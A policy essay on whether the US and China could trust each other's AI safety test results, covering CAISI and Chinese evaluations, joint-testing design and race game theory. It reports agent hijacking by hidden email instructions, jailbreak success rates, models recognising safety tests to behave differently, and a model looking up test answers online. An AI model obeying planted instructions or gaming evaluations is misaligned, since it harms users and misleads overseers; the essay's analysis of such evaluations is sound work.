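American and Chinese officials have to agree on a model's test results, such as how many dangerous laboratory problems it solved, before they can debate whether to restrict it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, has published at least six evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025, and Chinese institutes have tested American ones. Neither government is known to have accepted a result from the other.

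A test result will persuade a rival only if the rival accepts the method, the tester and the tester's access to the model. If a laboratory in Shanghai announced that an American model gave useful help with nerve gas, an official in Washington would want to see the test questions and know whether the laboratory had hoped for that result, and whether it had tested the product customers use or an altered copy. Chinese officials can ask the same questions about CAISI's tests.

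American testers have much better access to Chinese models than Chinese testers have to American ones. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI can run them on its own servers. The most capable American models are closed. OpenAI blocked its developer service in China in 2024, and Anthropic has refused to serve Chinese-owned companies since 2025, so a Chinese tester probably has to go through an intermediary and gets the model with all its filters on. For its capability tests, CAISI uses versions of American models with the outer filters off.

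### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI's first evaluation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with fixed scoring. Some were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, by the widest margin in software engineering and cyber tasks. One American model cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance.

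CAISI found larger differences in security. An AI agent that manages email receives its user's instructions and messages from strangers in a single input, so it may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. CAISI calls this agent hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. NIST's announcement gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, and 12 times a very small risk may still be small.

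CAISI also made openly malicious requests, using a common technique for getting round refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

In the last test, iHLS reported, CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones. DeepSeek's newest model, V3.1, still had fairly low rates of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for American models, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

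The announcement listed compliance with China's content rules as a defect, alongside a readiness to run malware. This made the whole evaluation harder for Beijing to accept.

### What changed in the later evaluations

| Published | Chinese model | Subjects | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Capabilities, political content | Modest progress on DeepSeek V3.1; repeated party positions much more in Chinese than in English |
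| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capabilities, cost | Weaker than its developer reported; cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Capabilities, hijacking, safeguards | Resisted hijacking fairly well; helped to build cyberattacks |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), tested with Britain | Cyberattack | Well below the best American models; its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |
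| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Cyberattack | The most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks |

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models became less uniformly negative. In 2025 it said DeepSeek's models were more expensive than comparable American ones, but in May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that V4 was cheaper on most of the benchmarks it compared. The hijacking results changed even more. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of the publicly known attacks it tried succeeded against the model. When CAISI used an automated system to design attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones.

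GLM-5.2 did less well at refusing dangerous requests. It refused most of the 30 clearly malicious cyber requests CAISI sent it, but none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack without any stated bad intention. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

The political test appeared again in December 2025 but has been absent from most later reports. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI had added questions since September and warned against comparing the two months' scores directly. Private testers have continued this work. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. Some Chinese models freely criticised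 the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and began listing the areas in which violations are documented.

The 2026 reports also show more concern with cyberattacks, and CAISI produced one of them with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected systems.

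That assessment is less open than CAISI's earlier ones in one important respect. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, pointed out that the assessment does not name the American models in its main comparison, which averaged 76.2 per cent on the test where Kimi K3 scored 32.2. A laboratory in Beijing therefore cannot repeat the comparison.

There may be a political reason. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told a Commerce Department testing body, evidently CAISI, to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models, according to Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. CAISI then published three more assessments of Chinese models within about three months. If the report is right, in practice the order restricted findings about American models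 much more than findings about Chinese ones. An American official could defend that as ordinary secrecy, but it would hardly encourage Beijing to see CAISI as impartial.

### Chinese tests of American models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published one of the most systematic Chinese safety studies in July 2025. The study tested American and Chinese models for seven dangers: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research outside human control, deception, self-copying, and collusion between AI systems. For each, it proposed a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross.

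The researchers found no model over a red line. None had crossed even the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research, but most had crossed it for manipulation. Some of the models trained to reason at length had also crossed it for deception or self-copying. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons. An update in February 2026 covered five of the dangers with harder scenarios and tested countermeasures. The laboratory organised its findings by danger, so readers learn more about dangers such as manipulation than about which country is ahead.

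Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, started a public monitoring platform in November 2025. Its first round covered 50 models from 15 companies in China, the United States and Europe, and four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia measures what a model can do and how reliably it refuses to do harm, then combines the two into a risk index, on which a very capable model with weak safeguards scores worst. Over the previous year, the highest risk scores had risen in all four areas. Because Concordia relies mainly on existing public benchmarks, others can repeat its work fairly easily, but developers may already have trained their models on the questions.

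Chinese developers also publish comparisons with American models. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that R1 alone was about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with the outer filters DeepSeek uses in its own service. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported a score of 84.5 per cent on a cyber benchmark, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The article dates the Mythos figure to that model's debut, so Z.ai apparently quoted an American result and did not test Mythos itself.

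Leading Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety results for the models they release. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, counted 857 models released by nine of these companies since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by launch day. The companies may have tested the others privately, but American officials cannot give much weight to unpublished tests.

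### Where the results agree

The two sides agree most closely on how capable Z.ai's models are at cyberattacks. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than twice its predecessor's score. This public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. American and British testers had measured the predecessor at 24 per cent, which fits Z.ai's account. Japan's government AI institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled from its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

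Private testers reached similar conclusions. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on its index of cyber abilities (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

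This agreement is real, but it is weak evidence of trust because both sides had reason to publish a high score. Z.ai advertised its model's skill as a way to find and fix flaws, while American officials reported it as a threat. Agreement that a safeguard had failed would be much better evidence, but CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, so there was nothing to compare.

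The testers agree less on general ability. On DeepSeek's own figures, V4 is level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI found it level with one released eight months earlier. Both results can be correct, because DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report and CAISI used others. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good reason to prefer its figure.

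CAISI combines its benchmark results using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On the published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. Anyone in China can check this arithmetic, but two of the nine benchmarks behind the scores are not public, including one on which V4 did badly, so outsiders have to trust CAISI's results on those two.

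### Does it matter that CAISI's findings help to sell American AI?

The announcement of the 2025 evaluation quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He described the exercise as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI. Because CAISI has a duty to promote American business, a Chinese reader could easily suspect a commercial motive. Axios's *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes an approving reaction, which said the evaluation confirmed "what people have long warned" about Chinese models.

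Politicians have since used CAISI's findings in the same way. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report with another House committee, cited the official finding on GLM-5.3 to warn businesses about Chinese models. The report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". That September, the Chinese journal 文化纵横 had translated a report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, and warned in its introduction that such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby for suppressing China.

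American companies also test their competitors. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time and never succeeded against Anthropic's own protected models. The result may well be right, but Anthropic loses sales when customers choose a free Chinese model.

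CAISI's defenders can reply that a security hole, such as an agent sending its user's password to a stranger, is real whatever the tester's motive. In DeepSeek's case, other evidence supports them. In January 2025, researchers from the American company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated attack to try 50 harmful requests on R1, and all 50 succeeded. The same method succeeded 96 per cent of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 and 86 per cent against GPT-4o. This suggests that R1's safeguards were very weak, but also that weak safeguards were not unique to Chinese models.

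CAISI has also published findings that are awkward for American companies. In the records of one cyber test, it found that GPT-5 had solved three tasks by looking up the answers online, and that another OpenAI model had solved one the same way. It found no DeepSeek model doing this. If CAISI only wanted to advertise American products, it would probably have left this out, along with GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking.

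CAISI's choice of what to compare is more open to objection. In its July 2026 safeguard tests, it ran the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' outer filters on. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no filters added, and acknowledged that the developers' online services might give different results. DeepSeek's *Nature* paper suggests they would. CAISI can fairly answer that people who download a model will run it this way, and that anyone can strip safeguards from open weights. The figures are therefore a good guide to the danger of releasing a model's weights, but a poorer guide to whether Z.ai or OpenAI runs the safer service.

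The defenders are right about most of the individual measurements, but the critics have a stronger case against the headlines, which presented a comparison of particular models, some open and some closed, as a judgment on two countries.

### A network without China

Governments friendly to Washington already have a forum for settling questions about testing methods. In November 2024 AI institutes from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety", as the American and British institutes had done with their own names earlier that year, but it describes the network's practical work fairly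 well.

The network has learned mostly from joint exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on one of Meta's open-weight models and found that small differences in set-up changed the results. In the second, in early 2025, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and the testers concluded that people still had to check the automated grading. The third, in July 2025, tested agents, including whether they leaked private information or helped with fraud. The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions about measurement, according to NIST.

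China was not a founding member and has not joined. No institute from mainland China took part in the language exercise, even though it included Mandarin. In February 2025 Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a coalition of existing bodies, so a foreign government that wants to compare test results has no single Chinese office to contact.

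Beijing could probably accept most of the network's technical advice, but had no part in writing it. Chinese membership would also be awkward for the existing members, who discuss weaknesses in unreleased models and would not want to share these with a rival. Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation, and could pass published methods between the two, but could not commit either side to using them.

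### What would a jointly accepted test need?

The two countries would need common tasks, and ExploitBench has come closest to providing them. Z.ai, CAISI and the British institute have all reported results on it without any agreement between their governments. It covers 41 flaws in one piece of software, a narrow basis for judging a model. It is also public, so a developer could train on it.

Secret tasks would prevent that, but the side that did not write them would have to take them on trust. Each country could instead write half of the tasks. Before the test, each would publish a digital fingerprint of its half, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word. Afterwards they would exchange the tasks, check them against the fingerprints and retire them. Alternatively, a neutral host could keep all the tasks secret and run the models itself. NIST has announced a programme that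 will give researchers a sequestered testbed, which may provide practical lessons, although Beijing would presumably not regard NIST as neutral.

Published methods would have to be very detailed. CAISI found that its scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower when it did not use a prompt recommended by Z.ai. In July 2026 it reported an ExploitBench score of 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, and two weeks later the joint report with Britain gave 24 per cent. A gap that small is harmless between friendly institutes, but Chinese and American teams should agree beforehand on how large a difference would require a retest.

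The two sides would also have to agree on how much effort testers should put into attacking a model. In January 2025 the American institute tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a public set of hijacking tests from ETH Zurich. The best existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. After the testers developed new attacks, the best one worked 81 per cent of the time against the same model. A government could make its own country's models look safe, without falsifying anything, by giving the attackers less time. The joint rules would therefore need to set how much time attackers get or let each side attack the other's models.

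Each country could then run the whole test separately and publish its results on the same day. CAISI already repeats a developer's work on a small scale. It reproduced Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 on two public benchmarks to check that it had set the model up correctly before relying on its own figures. Chinese testers can't do the same for the best American models without the companies' help, and a company may be reluctant to let a Chinese institute send thousands of difficult questions to a product it fears Chinese rivals will copy.

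A third party would avoid some of these problems. Singapore has taken part in the network's joint exercises and has good relations with both governments, though it has also signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration. A Swiss university might be easier for Beijing to accept. Either would need computing power, security good enough to hold an unreleased model, and enough time. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 took a week and was explicitly preliminary, partly because the model's hosting limited what the testers could run. The American think tank whose report 文化纵横 translated wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release. That may be fast enough for a warning, but two governments that distrust each other would need longer to agree on a result.

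None of these arrangements would help much if the model behaved differently during the test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that in a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the research lab Neo Research had found this in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model that recognises a test may refuse a request that it would grant to a real customer. Testers need the full record of the test to check the model's written reasoning for signs of this, or to check for answers copied from the internet. Both sides would therefore have to exchange complete transcripts as well as scores, including those in which a model explains how to break into a computer.

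## Does the race with Chinese models make a safety agreement harder?

Even if both governments trusted the same test result, either might hesitate to act on it, because a country that holds back a dangerous model for six months gives its rival six months to catch up. Many people conclude that the race between American and Chinese developers makes a safety agreement harder. They also tend to confuse each side's fear that its own caution will let the other win with the dispute over whose best practices the world should adopt. That dispute is a separate problem, because both sides would gain from common rules, though each would rather have its own.

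The fear of losing a race and the contest over standards need different remedies. A government that fears losing a race needs evidence that its rival is being careful too. In a standards contest, a government may believe everything its rival says and still refuse the offer because it wants a larger share of the benefits.

### The race in numbers

Suppose the United States and China each choose either to rush or to be careful, which means testing models thoroughly and delaying the risky ones. The scores are only illustrative, and higher is better.

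| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| US is careful | US 4, China 4 | US 0, China 3 |
| US rushes | US 3, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

Each country does best when both are careful, and worst when it alone is careful and loses the race. A country that rushes alone wins the race, but with a more dangerous model.

If p is the chance that China is careful, American care is worth 4p on average, while rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Care is better only if p is above two-thirds. An American president who was 60 per cent sure that China would be careful would rush (2.6 against 2.4), and a Chinese leader with the same doubts about America would do the same. Both countries would then get 2, although both wanted 4. Inspections could lead both to choose care if they raised each side's confidence to 70 per cent.

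Now suppose that rushing alone is worth 5, because the winner gains a lasting economic and military advantage. Rushing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from being careful, even when p is 1. Perfect inspections would not change that, because a president who was certain of Chinese caution would still gain by rushing. An agreement would need penalties large enough to make cheating unattractive. Trump described the stakes in similar terms in July 2026, when he said, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win," as Asia Times reported.

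Much also depends on the assumption that being careful alone has a payoff of zero. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the United States could adopt safety rules without losing the race, partly because it has about ten times as much computing power. In the first version of the game, if the payoff for being careful alone were 1.5, care would be the better choice whenever p was above one-third. If it were more than 2, the United States should be careful whatever China did. Disagreements about whether to race are therefore often about facts, such as how far ahead the leader is and how much time safety work takes.

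### The standards contest in numbers

In the second game the two countries choose rules for testing AI. Under American rules the United States gets 3 and China gets 1. Under joint rules each gets 2. If they keep separate rules, each gets 1.5.

China refuses the American rules because it does better with its own. Joint rules would be better for both governments than separate ones, but Washington may still hold out for American rules if it thinks China might yield. Suppose it thinks China will yield with probability q. Holding out is then worth 3q + 1.5(1 − q), or 1.5 + 1.5q, which is more than the 2 from joint rules if q is greater than one-third. Beijing could reason the same way and hold out for Chinese rules.

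With these scores China would lose by yielding, so Washington would gain nothing by holding out. Holding out would make more sense if Washington expected to change the scores. If most other countries adopted American rules, separate rules might become so costly for Chinese companies that their value to China fell to 0.8, and Beijing would then accept the American ones. Signing up allies and customers first could therefore be a sensible bargaining strategy for Washington. So could China's recruitment of members for WAICO, which makes it easier for Beijing to refuse. Both strategies take time, and until one succeeds the countries keep separate rules, which are neither side's first choice.

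The political scientist Stephen Krasner found this kind of conflict in his 1991 analysis of global communications. Governments disagreed about which point to choose on the "Pareto frontier", the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the example, American, Chinese and joint rules all lie on that frontier, but separate rules do not. Krasner explained the results mainly by the countries' interests and relative power.

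Powerful countries could not always do as they liked. Governments formed no common regime for remote sensing, where a country with satellites could photograph the others without asking. They did form one for the radio spectrum, because two countries that transmit on the same frequency interfere with each other, and neither can solve that alone. The spectrum rules later changed with the balance of power. AI resembles radio in that neither country can solve the problem alone, because an open-weight model published in one can undo a limit set in the other.

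### What the games leave out

Each game treats a country as a single player making one choice. In practice, companies decide when to release most models, and they make that decision again every few months. Repetition should make cooperation easier, since a government can respond to a broken promise in the next round, but it helps much less if one side expects a decisive victory. Nobody knows the true scores, and the two governments may disagree about them.

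The same officials handle the AI race and the safety negotiations at the same time. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would hurt Chinese companies most, while a limit on the computing power used for training would hurt American ones most. Either might be a good safety rule, but the country that had to give up more would naturally suspect its rival of using the standard to win the race.

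*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as a sliding scale rather than a choice between care and rushing. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

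A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it scores 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. With µ set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

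| What each team knows about skill | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| Only its own level | 67% | 56% | 75% |
| Every team's level | 67% | 42% | 75% |

The race is safer when the teams feel less enmity towards each other, when skill matters more relative to cutting corners (a higher µ) and, in most cases, when there are fewer teams. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill. When everyone's skill is public, the winner's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. At an e of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because it knows exactly how careful it can be and still win. At an e of 0.5, the same leader would choose 0.6.

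This finding is awkward for a dialogue in which two rivals may exchange test results, because both sides might cut more corners if Chinese officials learned that their best model was close behind. But the game-theory model only covers information about skill. It leaves out information about how carefully a rival tests, which would help in the first game. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can hinder trust, and that teams could agree to leave the dangerous equilibrium. The two governments would therefore do well to exchange testing methods and incident reports before they exchange scores on their best unreleased models.

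### How far behind are Chinese models?

For most of 2026, the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be closing. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American policy as at a crossroads because of the narrowing gap. On 9 October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

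Two months later, however, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places in the ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese article of 8 December. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. The gap of 18 points was up from 12 in late October and 4 in January.

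The January figure cannot be compared with the later ones, because Artificial Analysis introduced a new test on 27 October. Material whose questions or answers are not public now carries 60 per cent of the weight, up from 45 per cent. Four complex tasks for AI agents carry 55 per cent. On the one that tests independent research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13 per cent. The old test may have overstated the abilities of Chinese models, because more of its questions were public and could be used for training. The new test may also happen to concentrate on what these models do worst.

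The later increase in the gap, from 12 points to 18, is harder to dismiss because the test stayed the same. In about six weeks, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. But that period was short and included several American releases, and one strong Chinese model could reverse much of the change.

Estimates in months have varied less. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and about the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution on 12 November 2026, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in its headline later that month of a gap of up to nine months.

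Developers' own comparisons can make the gap look almost nonexistent. In the results Moonshot AI published when it announced Kimi K3 in July, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so outside estimates are a better guide. They support a US lead of roughly half a year, perhaps somewhat more by December.

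For a safety agreement, it is also most useful to measure the lead in months, because safety work takes time. An American company with a six-month lead over China could in principle delay a dangerous model by two or three months and still release it first, but its nearest competitor is usually another American company. In Huxiu's December figures, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind Claude Fable 5.2, while MiniMax-M4 was eighteen behind. If Anthropic wanted to delay a release, it would have to worry about OpenAI long before MiniMax. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not relieve that pressure unless it also bound the American companies to be careful together.

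### Computing power

The American lead in computing power is much larger than the lead in models. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China, while Astral Codex Ten gives a figure of ten times. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites a study that predicts a ratio of about eleven to one if Washington tightens its restrictions.

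National totals understate the difference between individual companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. Huxiu cites an estimate that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each have the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's total. Alibaba intends to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, Brookings notes, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

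Chinese companies have managed to stay within a year of the frontier with much less computing equipment, which suggests that a large supply of chips doesn't guarantee a long lead. One explanation is efficiency. Another is copying, which is tied to the dispute over chips.

That could change if AI begins to do much of the work of improving AI. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's model research tasks led by Claude, under human supervision, rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. A company with more computing power can run more of these AI researchers, which may help it build better ones. In the first game, this would raise the reward for rushing alone from 3 towards 5. A three-month delay would also set a company back further, because a rival could achieve more in that time. Anthropic expects the effect to lengthen the American lead. If so, the United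 States could be careful with less risk of losing its lead, but China would have more reason to fear that a pause would leave it permanently behind.

### Chinese models abroad

China has been more successful at getting people to use its models than at building the best one. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models from many companies. It measures use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing VC, found that Chinese models went from a negligible share of OpenRouter's traffic to more than half within eighteen months.

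Some of the successful models came from unlikely companies. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) reports that MiMo, from the phone and appliance maker Xiaomi, accounted for nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens within a year of its launch. LongCat 2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan trained entirely on Chinese chips, reached OpenRouter's top three in June 2026.

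OpenRouter is an unrepresentative sample of AI use. Its customers can change models easily and often care about price, whereas a large bank is more likely to have a contract with one supplier. According to Anthropic, businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than the best closed ones, and Anthropic and Google still earn more per token on OpenRouter. On the other hand, OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it privately. The figures are good evidence that Chinese models are popular with developers, but they don't measure China's share of all AI use.

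American equipment has helped these models to spread. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a platform. A Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips can sell its customers a DeepSeek model as easily as an American one. The American export programme keeps Chinese models out of its own packages, but it does not control which models run on American hardware elsewhere.

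Price has been the other great advantage of Chinese models, and it may be shrinking. In the figures Huxiu published in December, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 points at an average cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. Anthropic also says some Chinese companies now keep their best models closed. If both trends continue, fewer customers will have a reason to choose a Chinese model, although nobody can withdraw the models already published.

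Washington needs Chinese cooperation on safety more when Chinese models are close behind, even if they don't threaten America's lead. If an American company restricts a dangerous model to trusted customers, that protects the public only until someone releases a comparable model with open weights. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January.

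Beijing would also have many companies to supervise. Gul writes that the American frontier is largely a contest between three companies, while dozens in China can build competitive models. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity and µ both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent with two teams to 90 per cent with ten. That overstates the danger in one respect, since a company far behind is unlikely to win the race, but such a company can still publish a model that helps a criminal.

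### Does China talk because the United States is ahead?

Bessent said in May that the United States could have "fulsome discussions" with the Chinese on AI "because we are in the lead" (CNBC transcript, 2026). He doubted that the same discussions would be taking place if China were as far ahead. But according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators held in July that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, wrote that the "panic" in the United States made sense.

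Bessent was reassuring American viewers, and the Global Times Chinese readers, that talking to the other country was not a concession. The dates are better evidence than either account.

The timing of the talks does not fit Bessent's claim very well. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, yet the two governments held one round of talks in 2024 and then none for more than two years. Because the American lead lasted throughout, it cannot explain why they talked in some months and not in others, though a change in its size might. American models had just become much more capable when the presidents agreed on a dialogue in May. But Chinese officials also came to the first exchange in September, when their models had apparently caught up a good deal.

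The dates fit less well with the Chinese account, in which fear of losing brought Washington to the table. American fears about China were perhaps at their height in January 2025, when DeepSeek's success wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, but the new Trump administration showed little interest in reviving the Geneva talks. And in November 2026, with the American lead growing, Bessent kept promoting the dialogue and Trump met Xi again.

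Chen Xia, the columnist who accused Washington of seeking self-serving global rules, had a different explanation. Chen thought Trump wanted a success before the congressional elections in early November. Chen predicted a few "toothless" clauses on managing risk, and the September texts, which don't limit any model, came close to that. Chen also expected the policy of containing China to become more obvious after the vote. The US did then place new limits on China's access to chips, but the Shenzhen meeting also took place, and the dialogue continued after both.

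Nuclear history doesn't settle the argument either. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan to put them under international control. It signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when it was still well behind, and the first agreement limiting long-range missiles in 1972, when it had largely caught up. A weaker country may welcome talks because they slow the leader down, or refuse them for fear of making its weakness permanent.

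Anthropic's *2028*, published on the day of Bessent's interview, makes a more careful case for the lead. It argues that cooperation on safety is most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, and calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months. In a close race, it says, companies would feel more pressure to release models without proper checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly favours a longer lead, to allow more time to manage risks and to increase American leverage in negotiations. It also recommends faster work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other.

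The part about time is sound in theory and matches Armstrong and colleagues' result that a winner with a longer lead can take more safety precautions. But American companies would have to spend the extra time on safety, and competition with each other gives them reason to spend it on the next model. An American law that applied to all of them would deal with this better than a longer lead over China.

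The part about influence is weaker. Anthropic recommends lengthening the lead through tighter chip controls and action against copying, the measures Chinese negotiators object to most. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell further behind. That does not make the argument wrong, but an outside reader should want better evidence than the dates to show that pressure makes Beijing more willing to accept safety rules.

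### Is "race" the right word?

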